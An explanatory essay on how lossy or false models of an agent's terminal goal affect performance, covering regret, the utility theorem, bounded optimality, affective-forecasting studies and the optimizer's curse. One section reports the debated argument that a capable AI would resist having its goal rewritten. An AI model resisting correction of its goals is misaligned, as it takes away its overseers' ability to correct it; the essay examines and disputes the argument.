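# Lossy and false models of one's own terminal goal: when they help an agent and when they harm it

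## Terminal goals, models of them, and how performance is scored

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only as a means to something else. A student who takes an evening job to pay for a course wants the wages instrumentally. If her aim is to work in medicine, she probably wants the course instrumentally too. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls terminal goals "final goals", as does *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which defines them as the ends an agent values for their own sakes. Here, an agent is anything that picks among actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program.

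Any agent has to act on some model of its terminal goal. A beginner at chess wants to win, but at move ten she cannot see which positions win, so she chooses moves by counting material (one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook, nine for the queen). The count tracks winning fairly well, but it is the same for many positions that a master would tell apart, and sometimes it leads her to take a free rook and get checkmated.

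The true goal, U, is the one by which we score performance. The goal representation, V, is the model that the agent's choices actually depend on. Both assign numbers to outcomes. To measure how an error in V affects performance, we change only V and hold U fixed, along with the agent's speed, memory and information. Regret is the best attainable score on U minus the agent's score. A V is adaptive if the agent scores higher on U with it than with a faithful copy of U, given the same other limits. We hold U fixed because if it changed to match V, every agent would achieve its goal by definition and there would be nothing to measure.

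Whose goal U is depends on the case. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an agent that holds the preferences itself from one built to pursue its designer's preferences. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise the total of the numbers that a reward function gives it at each step. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) leaves open whether that function is inside the agent or its output arrives from outside with each observation. For an animal, a biologist may take U to be reproductive success, which the animal knows nothing about. U may also be a person's own goal, if people can be wrong about what they value.

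### Lossy, false and miscalibrated

A representation is lossy if it gives the same value to outcomes that U values differently, and false if it ranks or weighs outcomes differently from U. Suppose U gives three outcomes, A, B and C, the values 10, 6 and 0. A V with the values 8, 8 and 0 is lossy. It gives an agent no reason to prefer A to B, and an agent that picks between them at random will average 8 over many choices, when it could have had 10. A V with the values 6, 10 and 0 is false, and an agent using it takes B over A and loses 4 every time. The labels overlap a little, since giving A and B the same value also misstates the gap between them.

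An agent can also have its goal exactly right but be wrong about the world. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits at a stop for the 9:05 bus to the university, unaware that the service ended the day before. She knows what she wants, so her V is fine, and her means fit her beliefs. She doesn't reach the university because her belief about the bus is false. Bielecka and Miłkowski say that if we couldn't point to that false belief, we might have to call her irrational.

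Calibration is narrower than accuracy in general. It means that estimates match what turns out on average, so 70% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70% are true. Instrumental competence is how well an agent's choices score on U. The two often occur together, and Bielecka and Miłkowski call accuracy "a fuel for success", a phrase they borrow, though they concede that someone could understand the causes of climate change perfectly and have hardly any means of halting it. An agent can also have either calibration or competence without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A guest at a buffet who expects to enjoy every dish twice as much as he will is badly calibrated, but he still picks the dish he likes best. Overestimates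 can hurt a choice like his when he overestimates some dishes by a larger factor than others.

### Changes to V that cost nothing

Multiplying every value in U by a positive number a and then adding a constant b doesn't change which option has the highest expected value. The expectation of aU + b is a times the expectation of U, plus b, so the expected value of every gamble changes in the same way. The buffet guest is one example of this. Another is converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which doesn't change which day was hottest.

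A classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Bowling and colleagues restate, shows that these are the only changes that are always safe. The theorem puts four conditions on an agent's preferences over gambles. Completeness means that the agent has some judgement, if only indifference, about any pair. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Independence means, for example, that an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that for any outcome ranked between two others, the agent finds some gamble between those two exactly as good. Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces them, and that function is unique up to the choice of a and b.

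Many distortions of a goal are milder than an outright reversal. They keep the order of outcomes but change the distances between their values. Such a distortion does no harm if every option leads to one certain outcome, because the agent still picks the best one. It can do harm when some options are gambles. Suppose U gives outcomes A, B and C the values 10, 6 and 0, while V gives them 10, 4 and 0. The agent can have B for sure or take an even chance of A or C. The gamble is worth 5 under both U and V, but B is worth 6 under U and only 4 under V. An agent that follows V therefore gambles, and gives up 1 unit of U in expectation. Half the time it gets A and the choice looks good in hindsight, which is one reason to score choices by expectation rather than by how they happened to turn out.

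| Representation | A | B | C | Even chance of A or C | The agent takes | Expected score in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = U | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | B | 6 |
| V = 2U + 3 | 23 | 15 | 3 | 13 | B | 6 |
| Same order, different gaps | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 | the gamble | 5 |
| A and B merged | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 | B | 6 |

The size of the loss depends on the choices the agent faces. Suppose the gamble gives A with probability p and C otherwise. It is as good as B at p = 0.6 under U, but at p = 0.4 under the V with different gaps. Between those values, the agent gambles when it should not and loses 6 − 10p, which falls from nearly 2 just above p = 0.4 to nothing at p = 0.6. Outside that range, the false V is harmless. The merged V in the last row gets this choice right because the distinction it lost does not affect the choice, but it would do worse than the false V if the agent had to choose between A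 and B. Calling a representation good or bad makes little sense without saying which choices the agent will face.

When rewards come step by step, adding a constant to each one can change which behavior scores best, because longer options collect the constant more times. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it leaves a maze, so it hurries out. If 2 points are added to every step, the robot gains 1 point for each step it stays, so it never leaves. Bowling and colleagues prove a version of the utility theorem for stepwise rewards in which the reward function is unique only up to a positive scale factor, with no free constant. Multiplying by a positive constant is safe whether or not rewards come step by step.

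Some more elaborate changes are harmless too. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow from linguistics the distinction between form and meaning. They take the meaning of a goal representation to be the ranking it induces over ways of behaving, so two representations can differ in form and mean the same, as an active and a passive sentence can. Their example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, adds the goal of beating yesterday's time. If she rewards improvement and ignores backsliding, her best plan is to slow down and improve over and over, collecting the reward each time. If she also penalises backsliding, so that slowing down and then improving again earns nothing overall, her best plan is the original one. The general condition, due to Ng and colleagues in 1999, is that the added reward be a difference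 of potentials. This means that each state is assigned a number, and the bonus for a move depends on how far that number rises or falls.

Two representations of the same goal can differ in how easy they are to use. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" rank a person's weeks in roughly the same way, but Abel and Ho point out that it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid. They also recount an earlier theorem that in any standard finite environment, there is some way of dividing behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable that cannot be expressed by a reward function that depends only on the latest experience. If an agent can represent goals only as such reward functions, and its true goal is one of those divisions, it cannot have V = U.

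### Why a faithful representation is hard to beat

Suppose an agent can have a representation V that equals its terminal goal U. Could it do better with a different V? Let D be the set of options open to the agent, and let p(x|d) be the probability that option d leads to outcome x. The agent takes the option d_V in D that maximises the sum of p(x|d)V(x) over all outcomes x. The score of any option d is S(d), the sum of p(x|d)U(x) over all outcomes x.

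If V = U, the agent takes d_U, which by construction has the highest S in D. With any other V, the agent still takes something from D, so S(d_V) ≤ S(d_U) and regret is never negative.

The argument is short because the set-up makes four assumptions. One is that the agent optimises exactly, meaning that it finds the best option in D and that searching does not lower its score. Without this assumption, the result no longer holds. For example, an agent that looks only one step ahead might face a left path that gives 0 now and 10 later, and a right path that gives 1 now and nothing after. With V = U, it turns right and gets 1. With a false V that assigns 2 to the first step left, it turns left and gets 10. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) make this a design principle, choosing the agent's internal rewards for how well they serve the designer's goals.

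The proof also assumes that the agent has all the relevant information, so that the probabilities it uses are the ones that determine its score. If the agent lacks some of that information but its probabilities are the right ones given its evidence, they can replace p and the argument still holds. The argument can fail if the agent's estimates contain errors it does not correct for, or if the agent has no way to connect what it observes to U.

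V = U is a possible model only if the agent has unlimited precision, which the proof assumes. An agent that can store only three levels of value cannot represent a U with a thousand, so the question becomes which of several crude representations is least bad, or which best suits the choices the agent faces most often. Finally, the proof assumes that p(x|d) is the same whatever V is. This holds if nobody reacts to the agent's goal. If a rival can tell what the agent wants and acts differently because of it, the outcomes of each option depend on V, and d_U and d_V can no longer be compared using the same outcome probabilities.

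So a lossy or false V can be adaptive only where at least one of these assumptions fails. But a failed assumption doesn't make every lossy or false V adaptive. For example, randomly scrambling the short-sighted agent's values will usually make it do worse.

### Bounded optimality

No real agent satisfies the assumption that optimisation is exact and uses no resources. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) described the best attainable agent in terms of programs. They placed the utility function outside the agent, where it defines the problem the designer has to solve, and wrote that an explicit copy inside the agent is "by no means required".

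Russell and Subramanian then define two standards. A perfectly rational agent is the best of all possible mappings from what an agent has perceived so far to what it does next. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that a given machine can run, scored over the environments the designer expects. The two standards differ drastically in chess. A program that searches the game to its end will choose the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and lose on time. No program for an ordinary computer plays perfectly under tournament rules. The program that plays best under those rules is bounded-optimal, though Russell and Subramanian admit that nobody can yet say which program that is for a PC with eight megabytes of memory.

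One of their examples shows how much the best program can differ from the most accurate one. A machine has three decision rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. A deadline falls at a random time in the next ten seconds, and the machine acts on the best recommendation it has by then. Running only the 7-second rule, which gives the best recommendation, scores 0.21 on average because it finishes in time only 30% of the time. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule scores 0.25 on average, and no sequence does better.

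Their main application is a mail sorter, which reads addresses and routes letters to bins. Its designer wants accurate sorting with few rejects and no jams. A jam happens if the next letter arrives before the machine has finished with the current one. The optimal program is a sequence of neural networks that read zip codes, each slower but better than the last. Nothing in this sequence needs to describe how the designer balances accuracy, rejects and jams, because the choice and order of the networks already reflect that balance.

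Russell and Subramanian also consider a program that has to work without knowing how value depends on time, because the deadlines could follow any pattern. Their "universal" program runs through solutions suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on, and stops when a signal indicates that time is up. In the three-rule example, it beats the program tailored to the actual deadlines, provided it runs on a machine four times as fast. A speed-up of about four times is enough, even in the worst case, to make up for not knowing that part of U.

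Bounded optimality removes the automatic advantage of V = U. Programs are ranked by their score, whether they contain an explicit copy of U, a rough stand-in, or nothing recognisable as a goal. This doesn't prove that a crude representation beats a faithful one on any particular machine. The definition guarantees that a best-scoring program exists but provides no method for finding it, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve once the space of programs gets large.

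### Would a capable agent have a fixed goal?

We can score an agent against a fixed U without assuming that the agent has a fixed internal goal. People, mostly those who think about advanced AI, still disagree about whether very capable agents would have one.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* presents the standard argument that an agent will try to keep its terminal goal. A machine that wants only paperclips should expect fewer paperclips if someone rewrites its goal, so by default it will want to prevent tampering. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, objects that this explains why an agent with a single fixed goal would keep it, but not how it came to have one. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's.) In the usual picture, an agent has a "wrapper", an outermost loop that is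 aimed at one unchanging goal and decides when to deploy skills such as planning or chess. But the ability to win at chess comes from the skills, not from wanting paperclips, and the skills can serve many goals. Humans pulled far ahead of other apes without any such wrapper, and they change their goals often, sometimes gladly.

A process that selects for effective agents plausibly tends to favour those with stable goals, because shifting goals are wasteful. For example, someone who saves for a house one year and spends the savings on travel the next ends up with less of both. We can't tell from this argument how strong the tendency is compared with everything else that shapes an agent, but the human case suggests it can be weak.

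*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) raises another objection to the standard argument. An agent that abandons a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but by then the goal is no longer its own, so the agent never fails to take the means to an end it has at the time. This seems right if the only requirement is to take the means to one's current ends. It looks weaker against the agent in the proof above, which ranks all its options by U, including dropping the goal. That agent will keep the goal whenever dropping it would lower expected U.

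Some of the newer objections draw on existing AI systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the view that an intelligent agent is a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal, and points out that language models learn from texts full of conflicting human aims. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) runs models repeatedly on the same task and splits their error into bias, the part that is consistent across runs, and variance, the part that changes between them. For every task and frontier model in the study, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, though not all. The paper concludes that future failures are less likely to look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, variance in outcomes is indirect evidence about goals, because an agent with one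 fixed goal and a noisy way of choosing actions would also produce varied outcomes.

Anyone scoring an agent needs to specify which U they are using. Suppose the medical student gives up medicine at thirty and becomes a cellist. Her regret is very large by the goal she had at twenty, but it may be close to zero by the goal she has at forty.

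## People who are wrong about what they value

The medical student who became a cellist could explain herself in two ways, both consistent with everything she did. She might say that she wanted to be a doctor at twenty and wants to play music at forty, so her goal changed. Or she might say that she never really wanted to be a doctor, and that it took her ten years to notice she was following her parents' plan. In the second story, her U was the same throughout and her V was false.

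An agent that pursues U through a false model V makes the same choices as an agent whose goal is V. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that attributing a goal to a system only indicates how well a formal model of decision-making fits it. The agent's choices depend on V, so by that standard V will always fit at least as well as U, and no agent could be wrong about its own goal.

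If people can be wrong about what they value, something other than their choices must determine what U is. A person has no designer to ask, so a natural test is what she would do if she learned more. The relevant evidence should lead her to abandon V if it is a false model of her goal, but if V is her goal, she has nothing to correct. The test is imperfect because people can talk themselves into a new goal and then describe it as the one they always had.

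### Felt reward as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, propose that people learn about their own values from reward, meaning the brain's signals of pleasure, disgust and so on. On their account, a person treats reward as evidence of what she values, much as she treats a thermometer reading as evidence of the temperature, rather than simply learning to maximise it as a reinforcement learner does. She therefore needn't want to wirehead, which means taking control of her own reward signal, just as someone who wants a warm house has no reason to hold a match under the thermometer.

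Their example is a man who eats escamoles, which are ant larvae, without knowing what they are. He enjoys them and concludes that they are good. When someone tells him what he ate, he feels disgust and lowers his estimate of their value. Someone else then tells him that escamoles are very healthy, and he raises his estimate without any new feeling, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he realizes that he automatically recoils from putting insects in his mouth, so he would have felt disgust whether or not he valued the dish. He therefore takes back part of the downgrade.

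Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the man starts with a 30% credence that escamoles are contrary to his values and an independent 20% credence that he has an automatic aversion to them. Either one is enough to cause disgust, and nothing else causes it. Feeling disgust then raises the 30% to about 68% (0.3 divided by 0.44, the overall probability of disgust). Once he is sure he has the automatic aversion, the figure falls back to 30%, because the disgust is no longer evidence about his values.

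Critics object that this assumes there are facts about one's values to learn. Desires shift as people think and grow older, but a shift counts as learning only if it brings their beliefs closer to such a fact. A man who tries escamoles and likes them has learned what escamoles taste like, but it isn't obvious that he has also learned something about himself that was true all along. Similarly, a teenager who drops an ideal may have changed rather than learned something about himself.

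Wentworth and Lorell reply with the example of a television showing a computer-generated object, which they call a squirgle. No real squirgle exists, but viewers can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there in the next scene. They would find the picture much harder to predict without the idea of a single object. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person's values are likewise real to the extent that her rewards can be compactly described as coming from one consistent valuation. They admit that this is an empirical claim and that the sceptic is right if rewards don't compress well in this way, but they offer no data on whether rewards do.

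The same idea lets them distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. Pregnancy and ageing alter a person's rewards for a long time, so the shortest description has one set of values before and another after. Someone who thinks he wants power might find that he is squeamish about crushing people to get it, and realise that he would have been equally squeamish at any earlier time. One set of values describes all the evidence, so he was wrong about how much he valued power. A drug rush is a familiar fault in the reward signal, like half the television screen turning blue, so it fits neither case.

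This works better when the evidence clearly favours one description. Rats usually find very salty water unpleasant but seek it out when starved of salt. One commenter suggested that the rats value a stable body chemistry throughout, and the authors replied that this is right if one valuation compresses the rewards better than two. Drugs are a harder case. Some people who take a drug say that it hijacks their rewards, while others say that they love it. Both descriptions can fit the same history of rewards, and further evidence may not settle which is correct. The authors regard this as an ordinary limit on inference. They point out that in a Bayesian model of a gas, even knowing every particle's velocity leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature, yet temperature is still a useful idea. That reply is fair when the remaining uncertainty is small. But if the uncertainty extends to whether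 someone should take heroin at all, there may be no single U by which to score the choice.

Another doubt is whether a goal assigns a value to every outcome. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo suggests replacing utility functions with "goal-models", which represent how an agent wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how it is. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function can score almost any world, but typically from a few simple features. An architect with a goal-model of a cathedral has a rich sense of how its parts should fit together, but may not know how to score a cathedral that falls short, or whether to prefer a 40% chance of one design to a 60% chance of another. She keeps adjusting towards the ideal, as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each miss would be.

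Ngo describes the idea as inchoate, and it leaves open how to measure regret, since regret requires numbers. But it suggests two ways a person can be wrong about her goal that a table of values would miss. First, her ideal may depend on something that turns out not to exist, as when someone who has lived to serve God loses her faith. A reader of the post argued that a goal-model has an advantage here because it includes some account of why its parts matter, which gives her something to rebuild from. The second error is harder to fix. Ngo thinks people choose goals partly to maintain an identity, such as "I'm a good person", and avoid evidence that threatens it. If he is right, people will sometimes protect a false V from the rewards that should correct it.

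Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that an account of a person's values is incomplete if it covers only the explicit representations of value that guide her decisions. If that is right, a person could describe all of those representations correctly and still miss part of what she values.

### Errors in predicting feelings

Most of the experimental evidence concerns affective forecasting, which is predicting how one will feel. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked 571 students how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a break-up also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, giving an average of 3.89. The 36 students who had broken up with someone within the past two months reported an average of 5.42, slightly above the 5.27 that those who had never broken up gave for their current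 happiness. Predictions about starting a relationship were more accurate. Single students predicted an average of 5.79 for six months into a relationship, while students in relationships reported 5.91 or 5.71, depending on how long they had been with their partner.

This compares different people, and some of those who had broken up had presumably wanted to. The same researchers therefore studied tenure decisions, since almost no assistant professor wants to be refused a permanent post. They surveyed 33 assistant professors who were still waiting for a decision, 47 former assistant professors who had received tenure and 20 who had been refused it.

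| Average happiness, 1 to 7 | Tenure granted | Tenure refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, first five years | 5.90 | 3.42 | 2.48 |
| Reported, first five years | 5.24 | 4.71 | 0.53 |
| Predicted, next five years | 5.65 | 4.97 | 0.68 |
| Reported, next five years | 5.82 | 5.23 | 0.59 |

The professors were right that getting tenure would be better than being refused it, but for the first five years they predicted a difference almost five times as large as the one reported. Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of this kind of error to people not realising how good they are at making the best of bad news. They also urge caution because only seven people in the sample had been refused tenure in the previous five years.

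If we take U to be happiness, this is the earlier case of a V that keeps the order of outcomes but changes the gaps between them. Such a V can harm the professor if she has to give up some happiness for a better chance of tenure. Suppose that working every weekend would raise her chance by 20 percentage points but lower her happiness by 0.3 points over the same five years. Based on the predicted gap, she expects the extra chance to add about 0.5 points, so she works. Based on the reported gap, it adds only about 0.1, so working leaves her about 0.2 points worse off on average.

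Such errors matter more in some choices than in others. Coleman's review *Affective forecasting* (2022) describes kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 and later reported a rise of 15. They overestimated the gain by about 10 points, but a patient who chose the operation because he expected to feel better still chose well. In another study, people predicted that Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied with life than Midwesterners on an 11-point scale, but the two groups were nearly identical. Someone who moved to California because of that prediction would pay for the move and gain almost no life satisfaction.

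Researchers dispute how large the forecasting error is. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, point out that a typical study asks people to imagine an event and then predict how they will feel "in general", which people may take to mean how they will feel about the event. Afterwards the researchers ask how they feel in general, without mentioning the event, so the prediction and the later report may answer different questions. To test this, they recruited 439 students before the 2008 American presidential election and analysed the 394 who clearly favoured one candidate. Some students predicted their general happiness and others their happiness about the result, and the researchers also varied which question they asked after the vote. Across this and further studies, including one on exam grades, people accurately predicted their feelings about an event. They overestimated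 how strongly they would feel when they predicted their general feelings and then reported them without a reminder of the event. Making the question clearer reduced the overestimate.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine's team had left many contrary studies out of their meta-analysis and miscoded some of those they included. *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, the reply from Levine's side, reports the same pattern after making the recommended exclusions and recoding. It seems safest to say that people do overestimate how much single events will change their general happiness, and that some of the published error comes from how researchers asked the question. The difference between general happiness and feelings about a particular event matters a great deal for choices. A professor might know exactly how bitter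 she will feel whenever she thinks about being refused tenure, and still choose badly if she forgets how rarely she will think about it.

These studies don't show that people are wrong about their terminal goals. If the professor wants to be happy, and knows it, her error is about what will make her happy, like Alice's belief about the bus. If she wants tenure for its own sake, her happiness afterwards doesn't measure whether she achieved her goal. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, forecasts could still lead to errors about values, because a person who imagines a future reward may treat the imagined feeling as evidence of what she values. But the studies measured forecasts and feelings, and didn't test whether people use either to infer their values.

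Exaggerated forecasts of one's own feelings may sometimes be useful. *The effect of anticipated affect on persistence and performance* reports three studies in which people expected stronger feelings than they went on to have. In the first two, those who predicted the most joy at success and the most misery at failure persisted longer and solved more items on an intelligence test. If U is the number of items solved, the exaggeration seems to help, though people who care more about a test may both expect stronger feelings and work harder anyway. In the third study, some tasks had no solution, and people with extreme forecasts kept trying to solve them and performed worse overall. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* similarly proposes that imagining events as better or worse than they will be may prompt people to act in advance. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether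 extra effort can change the result.

### Posters, jam and the reasons people give

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) comes closest to showing people with a bad model of their own preferences. In the study, students evaluated posters and then chose one to take home. According to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two of the posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, including captioned photographs of cats. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others explained why they had chosen their degree subject. The second group rated the paintings at around 7 out of 9 and the humorous posters at around 4, and 95% of them took home a painting.

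The students who gave reasons chose differently from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons concentrate on features that are easy to put into words. A funny caption, for example, is easier to explain than the appeal of looking at water lilies every morning. The resulting V is lossy because it leaves out whatever the student can't describe.

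This is better evidence about values than the forecasting studies, because the standard is the students' own later satisfaction, and because the researchers changed only how the students thought about the options. But the students could still have made a mistake of prediction. Perhaps they knew they wanted a poster they would keep enjoying, but failed to foresee how quickly they would tire of a joke.

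Two earlier experiments had similar results. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings, and found that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts. In a second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. The experiments support the idea that analysing reasons changes preferences, but they are weak evidence that it makes preferences worse, because a student who prefers a jam that experts dislike may be right about what he enjoys. The poster study doesn't have this problem. The three experiments share an author, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent replications would be.

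The weights a person states can also differ from the ones he uses. Coleman describes undergraduates who were about to be assigned at random to a dormitory. They predicted that the buildings' physical features, which differed a lot, would affect their happiness more than the social features, which differed less. But when the researchers asked them directly, the students correctly said that the social features mattered more, even though they hadn't applied that weighting when comparing the dormitories.

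Experiments on choice blindness are weaker evidence about values than people sometimes suppose. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps and often gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. So a fluent explanation of a choice can be false. But the original choice may have reflected the person's taste accurately, and a preference between two similar strangers' faces is probably slight. The experiment shows that someone's account of her reasons is poor evidence of what her V is, but it doesn't show whether that V is good.

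### Choosing while unsure of one's own goal

Someone who accepts that she may be wrong about her goal can take this into account when she chooses. Suppose she has well-calibrated credences of 0.7 that her true goal is goal 1 and 0.3 that it is goal 2. Option F scores 10 if her true goal is goal 1 and −20 if it is goal 2. Option Q scores 2 either way. F might be giving up everything for a career in medicine, and Q might be taking a job that would be tolerable whatever she turned out to want.

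F's expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 and Q's is 2, so the agent should choose Q. An agent certain of goal 1 chooses F because it expects 10. It will be right about its goal 70% of the time, but its average score will be half what Q would give.

As with other false models, the harm depends on the choice. If c is the credence in goal 1, F is worth 30c − 20, which exceeds Q's value of 2 when c is above about 0.73. If the calibrated credence were 0.8, F would be the better option and false certainty of goal 1 would do no harm. An agent falsely certain of goal 2 also does no worse than the calibrated agent here, because both choose Q.

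The difference is bigger when the agent can learn its goal before choosing. It then takes F in the 70% of cases where goal 1 is true and Q in the rest, for an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Learning the goal is therefore worth up to 5.6 to the uncertain agent. An agent that is certain of goal 1 chooses badly and also has no reason to check, since it expects 10 with or without the information.

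An imperfect check can also help a lot. Suppose the agent tries out a life like F for a month, and the experience points to the correct goal 90% of the time. Acting on the result gives an expected score of 6.38. If the check is no better than a coin toss but the agent believes it is 90% reliable, the expected score falls to 1.5, which is less than the agent would get by taking Q without checking. A student who trusts a list of reasons for liking a poster may be in this position.

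| What the agent does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Feels certain of goal 1 and takes F | 1 |
| Trusts a worthless check | 1.5 |
| Stays unsure and takes Q | 2 |
| Follows a check that is right 90% of the time | 6.38 |
| Learns the goal, then chooses | 7.6 |

These figures leave out noise in the agent's estimates of each option, a separate source of error. They also assume that both goals use the same scale, so that losing 20 by goal 2 is twice as bad as gaining 10 by goal 1 is good. The utility theorem doesn't supply such a scale, because it leaves each goal's multiplier and constant free. The constants don't matter here, because they add the same amount to F and Q, but the multipliers do. F is better than Q by 8 under goal 1 and worse by 22 under goal 2. Weighted by credence, these differences are 5.6 in favour of F and 6.6 against. Multiplying all of goal 2's values by 0.8 leaves the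 agent's preferences under goal 2 alone unchanged, but it lowers the second figure to about 5.3, so the agent should now take F.

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have the same difficulty comparing what is at stake under rival moral theories. One proposal is to rescale each goal's values so that its best and worst options differ by 1. F then wins in this example, because with only two options the agent follows the more probable goal. But suppose we add a third option that scores −100 under goal 1 and 2 under goal 2. The agent would never take it, but it widens the range for goal 1 so much that F's advantage under that goal shrinks to less than a tenth of its former size, and Q wins again. It's hard to see why an option that nobody wants should determine whether to go to medical school.

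In comments on their post, Wentworth and Lorell say that people maximise expected utility as usual, averaging over uncertainty about their values as they do over any other uncertainty. This also requires a shared scale, which their account may partly provide. If two candidate goals are rival explanations of the same stream of rewards, each has to predict how strong those rewards will be, so the strength of a felt reward could serve as a common unit. That might work for someone unsure whether she prefers medicine or music. It is less convincing for someone torn between enjoying her life and a duty that she expects to bring her no reward.

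## Choosing by noisy estimates of value

The agent choosing between F and Q knew exactly how each option would score under each goal, but most agents have to estimate. Someone looking for a flat might spend ten minutes in each of three and guess how much she would enjoy living there. Her guesses may be wrong because she has missed something about a flat, such as the neighbour's drum kit, or because she misjudges how much she cares about having a balcony. Both kinds of error make her estimates noisy, and the arithmetic is the same for both. On average, the noise makes her too optimistic about the flat she picks, though that flat may still be the right one to pick.

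### Why the best-looking option disappoints

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose her estimates are unbiased, meaning that her errors would average out to zero if she estimated the same option many times. Her estimate of the option she takes will still be too high on average, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive.

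Suppose someone is choosing between three equally good flats, each with a true value of 0, and the errors in her estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If she picks the flat with the highest estimate, she will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate grows with the number of flats, from 0.56 with two to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

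Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that, for any unbiased estimates, the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. Let a be that option and b the option that is truly best, and write e for estimates and v for true values. Since b is truly best, v_a is no higher than v_b, so e_a − v_a ≥ e_a − v_b. Since a has the highest estimate, e_a − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b. The overestimate of a is therefore at least as large as the error in the estimate of b. Which option is b doesn't depend on the estimates, so that error averages zero, and the overestimate of a must average zero or more.

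When the flats are equally good, her disappointment is at its largest, but she can't choose wrongly. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, she overestimates her choice by 0.54 on average and picks the best flat 73% of the time. If they are −2, 0 and 2, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and she picks the best flat 92% of the time. (The overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the paper (2007). An error in their simulation had originally made them less than half as large.)

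Shared errors have a different effect. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil company comparing ways to develop a field, where every estimate relies on the same guess about how much oil is there. Suppose two plans are equally good, and the estimate of each is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the company overestimates its chosen plan by 5 on average. If the errors always match, the average overestimate is zero. Matching errors move both estimates together, so they can't change which plan the company prefers, but they can still lead it to develop a field it should leave alone.

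A blog post with the same title as the paper, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), emphasises that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and that the decisions needn't be bad. It considers a tree of decisions, where someone makes the best choice in each of several situations and then adds up the expected results. For example, a clinic might use trial results to choose between two treatments for each type of patient. Each choice may be the best available on the evidence, but the total of the estimated benefits will be too high. This is a problem if a funder uses the total to decide whether to open the clinic.

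### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with what one expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of flats follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate x is the true value v plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance s². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v given x is proportional to

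exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(x − v)²/(2s²)).

Collecting the terms in v gives another normal distribution, whose mean, x/(1 + s²), is the corrected estimate. If the noise variance s² is 1, the agent halves the raw estimate, and if it is 3, she divides it by four. With a prior mean m and a prior variance t², the corrected estimate is (s²m + t²x)/(s² + t²), so the noisier the raw estimate, the closer the corrected one is to m.

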